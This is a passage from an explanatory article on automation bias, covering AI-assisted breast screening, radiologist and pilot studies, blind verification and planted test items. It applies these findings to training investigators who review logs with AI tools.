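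Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is also hard to interpret because it covers only diagnosed cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves a difference of 65. Chance may explain part of that difference, and the rest is probably cancers in the comparison group that nobody had yet diagnosed. If those cancers are dangerous, the comparison group's true recall was well below 73.8%, but if they would never have caused harm, the extra detections in the AI group were partly a burden.

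The types of cancer suggest that many of the extra finds were useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most of those were small. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, it also had fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40. That difference could easily be chance, but a tool can find more overall while finding less in one category, so investigators who adopt one should also compare its results by type of record.

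Detection was also higher with AI support in ordinary use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI support. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may account for some of the gain.

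### Deliberately wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what radiologists do when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI system. The ratings for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong ratings for 12 of the next 40.

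| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was correct, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when it was wrong. Every mammogram came with a rating, so the difference in accuracy presumably reflects both the help from correct ratings and the harm from wrong ones. Choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer, since two neighbouring categories may lead to the same treatment.

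A pilot study from the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, did measure how readers performed alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers judged mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median recall fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely at those images. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

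The same readers handled the tool's false alarms better. Of the healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. One example suggests that low scores from the tool may have reassured them. The tool marked three areas on a healthy woman's images but gave them low scores, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

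Experience seems to protect readers more from an AI tool's false alarms than from its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Experts can examine an artery the AI has marked and reject the finding, but they have no particular spot to examine when the AI misses an aneurysm.

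### How both results can hold

A tool that rarely errs can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making its own errors harder to catch. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and that a radiologist working alone would find 70% of the cancers, whether or not the tool would mark them. The tool marks 90 of the cancers. With its help, the radiologist finds 80% of the marked cancers but only 40% of the unmarked ones, so the total found rises from 70 to 76. The drop from 70% to 40% is about the size of the one in the Nottingham study, and the other numbers are invented.

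| Cancers found | Radiologist alone | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 90 marked | 63 | 72 |
| Among the 10 unmarked | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 70 | 76 |

Total misses fall from 30 to 24, but misses among the cancers that the tool overlooked double from three to six. The tool raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points for marked cancers and lowers it by 30 for unmarked ones, so it must mark more than three quarters of all cancers to reduce total misses. In the Nottingham test set it marked 26 of 40, or 65%, but experiments like this usually include more errors than a tool would make in ordinary use.

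MASAI measured the overall effect of using AI, while the experiments measured how readers respond to its errors, so the results don't contradict each other. Lång and colleagues argue that access to the AI's scores did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. That evidence covers only commission errors. Omission errors would appear among the interval cancers, and those data came three years later. They show that any extra omission errors did not outweigh the tool's benefits by much, but they don't rule out such errors.

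Second readers may be more sceptical of a first opinion when they know it came from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final decisions were still less accurate with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. In MASAI, most examinations had no second reader to correct mistakes.

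The radiologists may also have come to trust the AI more during the trial. After the first 80,000 women, 20% more cancers had been found in the AI group than in the control group, and by the end the difference was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the AI and trusted it more after they saw the test results of women they had called back. This feedback is uneven, because a radiologist soon hears that a flagged woman had cancer, but a cancer in an examination with a low score may take two years to appear. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance on the AI could develop over time.

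### Rare targets and missed targets

AI sorting changes how often a reader encounters a cancer, which alone can change how many cancers the reader misses. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, and other researchers have found in laboratory experiments that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like. When targets are rare, people become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target, and they stop searching sooner.

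Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study.

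| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Study session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on healthy images | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. The 15 cancers missed in normal work had visible signs, since all six radiologists in the later session found the same seven and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

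The two conditions differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was real work and the other a test. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, which would have narrowed the gap. But radiologists in a test have no waiting list and may look harder because they know that researchers will score them. The laboratory experiments make the prevalence effect a likely cause of the 18-percentage-point gap, though perhaps not of all of it.

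### A rich pile and a poor pile

The MASAI team used this effect deliberately. They showed radiologists the risk scores to make them more inclined to suspect cancer in high-scoring images and less inclined to in low-scoring ones. Lång and colleagues report how the cancers found among the first 80,000 women, half of whom were in the AI group, were distributed across the scores.

| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
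|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The women whose images scored 10 made up 7% of those screened and had 85% of the cancers found, so cancer was no longer rare among the images in this group. Readers did not simply accept the AI's risk scores, however. Even in the 1% of women with the highest risk, whom they were instructed to call back, they called back only 39%.

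A radiologist reading images that score 1 to 7 can expect to see about 5,000 before finding a cancer, which takes 100 hours at 50 images an hour. The low score and the rarity of cancer both encourage the radiologist to dismiss each image quickly, and nobody else will look at it.

The trade is good if few detectable cancers lie in the poor pile, but the table doesn't show how many the readers missed there. Norwegian data give some idea. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, with the version of Transpara used in MASAI, 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. If the 82 interval cancers in the AI group split the same way, about 45 of them scored below 10. Recall would then be roughly 89% in the rich pile and 53% in the poor one, compared with 80.5% overall.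 With a newer version, the Norwegian figure rose to 93.5% for cancers found at screening but was 44.5% for interval cancers, so the update mainly improved scoring of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

AI sorting probably didn't cause most of the gap between the piles, because cancers that are hard to see tend to get low scores. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers that were found after screening with a related, three-dimensional kind of X-ray. Of the 19 that the AI had scored 1 to 7, 12 showed nothing suspicious even in hindsight, so a second reader would be unlikely to have found them. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening. If that gain shrinks in proportion to the number of cancers in the pile, reading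 all of MASAI's lower-scoring examinations a second time would have taken nearly 49,000 extra readings and found only about four more cancers.

It is unclear how much of the trial's benefit came from the readers' changed expectations, because the trial introduced the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the same AI on the comparison group's images. The researchers can then compare how radiologists judged similar images with and without seeing a score.

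The same shift can happen within a single image. In an earlier eye-tracking study led by Gommers, radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* notes that their overall accuracy improved.

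Sorting may help log analysts less than it helps radiologists. In the million-entry example, relevant entries were about 72 times as common in the flagged pile as in the full log, yet only 0.72% of the flagged entries were relevant. That is close to the 1% at which the radiologists in normal work missed 30% of cancers, and far below the 7% in MASAI's enriched pile, so the analyst is still looking for something rare. The prevalence effect is also a problem for the lawyers' elusion test, because its readers search a sample that contains almost nothing relevant.

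### Limits for investigations

Tumours will look much the same next year, so developers can train screening tools on past examinations. The makers of Transpara trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. An investigator, however, may be looking for a method of attack that nobody has recorded before. Even screening tools don't always work at a new site without adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers connected Google's system to live images at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold.

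MASAI covered one country, one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. It followed a single round of screening, which is too short to show whether radiologists lose skill by relying on AI.

Biopsies and the cancer registry eventually revealed most of the mistakes that mattered. Investigations rarely have a comparable record. Without later confirmation, nobody can calculate a figure like MASAI's 80.5%, and analysts who hear only about the tool's successes will trust it more over time. Planted test items can provide some of the missing feedback.

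A tumour also doesn't adapt to how a hospital reads images, whereas an intruder can disguise important log entries so that the AI puts them in the group that gets the least attention. MASAI's reassuring result for low-scoring images depends on dangerous cancers getting low scores only by accident.

A radiologist looked at every examination in MASAI, whatever its AI score. Many triage systems don't require this. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a design in which specialists don't see eye images that the AI has cleared. Recall fell significantly for two of the three diseases, diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration. Making the AI more cautious recovered some of the lost recall for diabetic retinopathy but little for macular degeneration, even though specialists then had many more images to read.

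As in the eye clinic, people reviewing logs usually don't open any of the unflagged entries. To match MASAI's minimum in the million-entry example, an analyst would have to read each of the roughly 990,000 unflagged entries once. At ten seconds each, that would take about 2,750 hours.

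## Training investigators to check flagged results

Training can give investigators feedback on the records they miss, which they usually don't get in casework. It aims to teach them to notice when a flagged item is wrong, to find relevant records that the tool did not flag, and to keep the skill of working without the tool. Experiments suggest that practice with wrong flags does little to help people find unflagged records, so a course has to include practice at both tasks.

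### Warnings and first-hand experience of failure

In a second flight-simulator experiment, Skitka's NASA report tested several remedies with 144 students. The aid again gave no message at six events and a wrong directive at six others. Some students were told that they could check its directives against the gauges, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

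| Instructions | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned about both errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a significant difference, cutting commission errors by about a third. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive had no effect. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the remedies reduced them, probably because people get no cue to check when the aid is silent.

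Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. A difference of less than about 0.7 omission errors would not have reached significance, so the pairs may have had a modest advantage. Working in pairs was also a weak form of double-checking, because both students watched the same messages on the same screen and the co-pilot had to do 75 multiplication problems as well.

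Evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students they held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often, though this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

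Letting people experience a failure may work better than describing one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

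The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Warned only | Warned and shown misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 8 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 2 of 9 | 2 of 11 |

Students who had practiced with misses made far fewer omission errors at the first missed fault. By the second, students who had only been warned did about as well, probably because they had now experienced a miss. In the simulator, an overlooked fault soon pushes the cabin's air out of its safe range, but an overlooked log entry usually has no visible effect. Log analysts will therefore learn this lesson only if a trainer shows them what they missed.

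The practice did not reduce commission errors. When the aid misdiagnosed the final fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the rate was roughly the same in both groups. Most of these students had not looked at every reading needed to check the diagnosis, but about a fifth had and still followed the aid. Telling that fifth to check would not have been enough, because they also needed practice in interpreting what they found.

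In an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses rather than missed faults. The trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Both experiments were small, and neither shows how long the effect lasts. Together they suggest that trainers should demonstrate every kind of failure they want people to catch.

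*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These results are consistent with that if "prevented" means eliminated, because training reduced particular errors but none of the groups stopped making them.

### Judging before seeing the tool's verdict

Analysts who write down their own judgment first can compare it with the tool's answer. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. They recruited 260 people online and analysed the results of 199. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

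In the basic designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, they saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
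| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people without AI did much better on meals where the AI was wrong. The designs also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing design and 72% when they saw the suggestion at once, so those using the forcing designs may have rejected some good advice too. The main results pool the three designs, so they don't isolate the effect of judging first. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision.

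Forcing methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study in which three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The methods were especially ineffective among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

If recording a verdict first adds five seconds per entry, reviewing 10,000 flagged entries will take about 14 hours longer than the 28 hours in the million-entry example. If the analyst sees only flagged entries, judging first also can't uncover records the tool missed, and the analyst knows before reading each entry that the tool flagged it. A team can address both problems by mixing some unflagged entries into the queue and hiding the flags until the analyst has judged each entry. The unflagged entries also serve as a small elusion test.

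### Doctors who had trained to use AI

General courses on AI leave a lot of automation bias in place. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

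| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the reasoning scores differed by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

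These are commission errors, and the trial did not test whether physicians notice what a tool fails to flag. It also had no untrained group, so physicians might have made even more errors without the course. Studies comparing trained and untrained clinicians have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after learning about cognitive bias, and another study in which similar training did not help medical students.

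A later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a warning system instead of more teaching. All 72 physicians had AI training and received advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured light beside each recommendation, based on three other language models' ratings of its accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

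The light directs attention to the cases that most need checking, which would help an analyst with a long queue. But people may also trust the light too much. If the other models make the same mistake, the light will turn green and make a wrong answer more convincing. The Hugging Face investigation showed that a second AI opinion can be worse than the first.

### Blind verification

In blind verification, a second person examines the same evidence without knowing what the first one concluded. The false fingerprint identification after the 2004 Madrid bombings shows the risk of skipping this step. Three FBI examiners agreed on the match, but those who reviewed the first examiner's work knew what that examiner had concluded. A court-appointed expert later agreed as well.

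The best evidence for blind verification comes from *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), a test of 169 fingerprint examiners. They made six false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one. They also wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the matching pairs of prints. Many examiners judged each pair independently, so the researchers could work out that a second opinion would have caught all of the false identifications and most of the wrong exclusions. Verifiers in practice may catch fewer errors if they can guess the first result.

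A second examiner can easily guess the first examiner's conclusion if colleagues send only proposed matches. A blind system therefore has to include some items that the first examiner rejected, which adds work. In the million-entry example, the careful analyst confirmed 153 entries, of which 54 were relevant and 99 were false alarms. Mixing them with 153 dismissed entries would give a second analyst 306 to read, which would take about 51 minutes at ten seconds each.

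If the second analyst had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, they would accept only about one of the 99 false alarms. But they would also reject 13 or 14 of the 54 true finds, which the team would lose if it required both analysts to agree. Document review teams lost relevant documents this way when they required contract lawyers and the software to agree. The team should instead send disagreements to a third person or discuss them with the log open.

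Blind verification takes much more time when it is used to find misses. To recover the 18 relevant entries that the first analyst dismissed, someone would have to reread all 9,847 dismissed entries, which takes about 27 hours. Rereading them would still not find relevant entries that the tool never flagged.

### Controlling the order of case information

Linear sequential unmasking controls when an examiner learns about a case. Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA analysis in 2008, and Dror and colleagues developed the linear version in 2015. A fingerprint examiner who uses it works through these steps:

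1. Examine the mark from the scene and record its features before seeing any suspect's print.
2. Compare the prints and record a conclusion, with a level of confidence.
3. Receive further information only if the work requires it, starting with the least suggestive.
4. Record any change to an earlier judgment and the reason for it.

A log analyst could follow the same order. The analyst would first receive the log and a neutral question, such as which accounts signed in to a server outside office hours. The analyst would see the tool's summary later, and only after that, if at all, learn which employee the detective suspects.

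There is good evidence that suggestive information changes experts' conclusions, including those of the fingerprint examiners who reversed earlier decisions after hearing about a confession or an alibi. There is much less direct evidence that laboratories make fewer errors after adopting the procedure. The written record has a more certain benefit, because a defence lawyer or supervisor can see whether the analyst changed a finding after learning whom the police suspected.

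Withholding information from analysts adds administrative work, since somebody who knows the case has to decide what to release and when. Withholding too much can also cause errors, so the case manager should hold back theories about who is guilty but share the facts about routines that analysts need to recognise harmless activity.

### Planted test items

Airport X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, a system called threat image projection. The screener gets feedback after finding or missing one, and supervisors can measure how many each screener finds. Screeners also see threats more often than they otherwise would. In laboratory work published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with full feedback, in which targets were common, reduced misses when targets became rare again.

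Planted images don't guarantee good screening. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US investigators got mock weapons or explosives past airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered screening of people as well as bags, so the failures don't measure the effect of planted images.

The Houston Forensic Science Center showed that a laboratory can plant test items in ordinary casework by submitting 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Its analysts had completed 901 of them by the end of 2018 and recognised only 51 of those as tests. Analysts may take extra care when they recognise a test, so a high detection rate on obvious test items is weak evidence of how well they perform in ordinary casework.

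A supervisor can test the tool by planting a relevant entry in the raw log and checking whether the tool flags it. To test the analyst, the supervisor can plant a false entry in the analyst's queue and check whether the analyst rejects it. A false entry that the tool would never flag doesn't test how well the analyst checks flags.

A supervisor needs about 72 planted items to estimate one investigator's detection rate to within ten percentage points, if the true rate is 75%. At two items a day, that takes more than seven working weeks. Each item also has to look realistic, yet investigators must never mistake it for evidence. A police unit should plant the items in a working copy of the log, keep a sealed list of them, and remove them all before anyone writes a finding.

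### Losing the skill to work without the tool

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied skill loss at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during examinations. They compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in examinations done without AI during the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

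| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was available | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. If so, they lost attention or habit as much as knowledge, since experienced doctors are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months.

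Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A heavier workload alone may cause doctors to find fewer adenomas. Detection with AI was also lower than it had been before the tool was introduced (last row of the table), which supports this doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so something else probably changed too. The study is a reason to monitor how doctors perform without the tool, but it is weak evidence of how large any skill loss is.

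A common suggestion is to schedule regular work without AI. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, so if the decline was a real loss of skill, that much practice did not prevent it. Feedback on the work may matter more than the number of hours spent on it.

A study of airline pilots suggests that drills in typing search commands would not train the skills investigators are most likely to lose. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. In log review, the equivalent skills are deciding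 which source to examine and noticing when records contradict one another.

New analysts may not yet have investigative skills to lose. An engineer in one security operations centre told Thurner and colleagues that juniors can ask a language model their questions, freeing senior staff for more important work. This helps juniors become productive sooner, but they may get less practice forming theories and less correction from experts. A centre could have them investigate some closed cases unaided and then compare their findings with the known outcomes.

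### A half-day exercise

A single exercise can cover both wrong flags and unflagged records. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a partial precedent from medicine, a pilot in which second-year students had a lecture on AI's limits and then an exercise with a chatbot. The following design for log analysts is an untested illustration.

Trainers prepare a log of 5,000 entries from a weekend break-in at a fictional company. A tool has flagged 24 entries and written a summary. Twenty-three of the flags are right, so trainees have good reason to trust the tool. The case folder also contains a list of the company's machines, its backup schedule and a register of approved changes. Trainees know the tool can make mistakes, but not how many it made or what kinds.

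The four hours could run as follows:

- For 30 minutes, the trainer uses a different log to show the tool missing an event, raising a false alarm and writing a bad summary.
- For 30 minutes, trainees judge a short extract of the main log without seeing any flags.
- For 105 minutes, they investigate with the tool's full output and write their findings.
- For 30 minutes, each trainee blindly checks ten of another's decisions, including some dismissals.
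- For the last 45 minutes, the trainer reveals the planted errors and shows the records that expose them.

| Planted error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| **Omitted source.** The log covers six of the company's seven machines. | List every machine that appears in the log, compare it with the company's list and ask for the missing log. |
| **Missed event.** The intruder created a new administrator account, and the tool did not flag this. | Notice the account in a later flagged sign-in, search for its name and trace it back to its creation. |
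| **False flag.** The tool reports a large overnight transfer as data theft. | Check the time, destination and account against the backup schedule. |
| **Misleading summary.** It describes a firewall change as approved maintenance. | Open the cited entry, see that the intruder wrote the description and look for the change in the register of approved changes. |

Trainees learn from the omitted source to compare the data with a separate record. The Hugging Face investigators did this when they traced messages to their authors, as did Danish police when they compared converted files with the originals.

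A trainee who reads 200 of the 4,976 unflagged entries at random has only a 4% chance of seeing the missed event. Following an account, a password or a period of time from one confirmed record to the next is much more efficient. People can also use this skill when no tool is available.

The false flag is based on a manager's complaint to Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious. The misleading summary resembles the account that excused a malicious pull request during the Hugging Face investigation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, confident language could make automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it found tested this directly.

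Trainees should also look for what the summary leaves out. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), a collection of answers by two incident-response consultants, John Allspaw asks how an AI that builds a timeline chooses which events to dismiss. A trainee can look for omissions by picking a few confirmed events from the log and checking whether the summary includes them.

For each planted error, a trainee could earn one point for noticing a problem, one for citing the record that proves it and one for correcting the finding. The trainer should report these scores separately. Bahner and colleagues found that students who made one of two kinds of error were no more likely to make the other, so a trainee with a good total could still be unable to find any missed events.

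The trainer should also count how many of the 23 correct flags each trainee rejects. Otherwise, a trainee who rejects every flag could score well. Some later logs should contain no planted errors, so that trainees don't learn to keep searching until they find four.

One planted error of each kind is too few to certify an individual, because a person who normally finds half of missed events has an even chance of finding the planted one. The exercise is more useful for testing the course, with half of a group reviewing the log before the training and the other half afterwards. Even then, if 10 of 20 trainees find the missed event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 27% to 73%. Giving trainees a second log some months later would show whether the effect of the training lasted.

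### Quotas and the time to check

Training can't help much if analysts have no time to use it. To catch a wrong verdict from the tool, an analyst has to check it properly and recognise that it is wrong. Training mainly improves recognition, but a quota limits how many verdicts analysts can check properly. In the invented example below, training raises the recognition rate from 50% to 80%.

| | Wrong verdicts checked | Recognised when checked | Caught overall |
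|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Training only | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Twice the time only | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Doubling the time for checks helps more than training here, though it probably costs much more. Training still helps under a quota, so the objection is strongest when managers use a course to justify raising the quota.

They may also overestimate how much time a tool saves. Allspaw points to a 2025 METR study in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A manager should therefore measure how long a proper check takes and allow for that time when setting a quota.

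Making checks easier may help when extra time is unavailable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For log review, this favours a short claim with a link to the original entry over a long written justification. Allspaw's colleague Beth Adele Long similarly complains that a long block of AI-written text takes much more effort to assess during an incident than a colleague's brief statement.

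Managers can also reserve full checks for decisions that are hard to undo. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account is not a big problem, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Arresting the wrong person or closing an alert about a real attack can do far more damage. A unit could automate account locks but require blind verification before an arrest.

### What official rules require

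Recent official guidance calls for training and human review but leaves much of the method to police forces. Europol's *AI bias in law enforcement* (2025), a practical, non-binding guide for police, recommends training staff who work with AI tools and having people evaluate the output.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as a face search, two competent and trained people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion. Lawmakers can exempt police from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect in late 2026.

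Since January 2026, California law has required police reports written with AI to disclose its use. The officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI-written draft, so a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report and any recording of the incident. But the law does not require testing whether officers can spot false or missing facts, and it sets no minimum time for the review.
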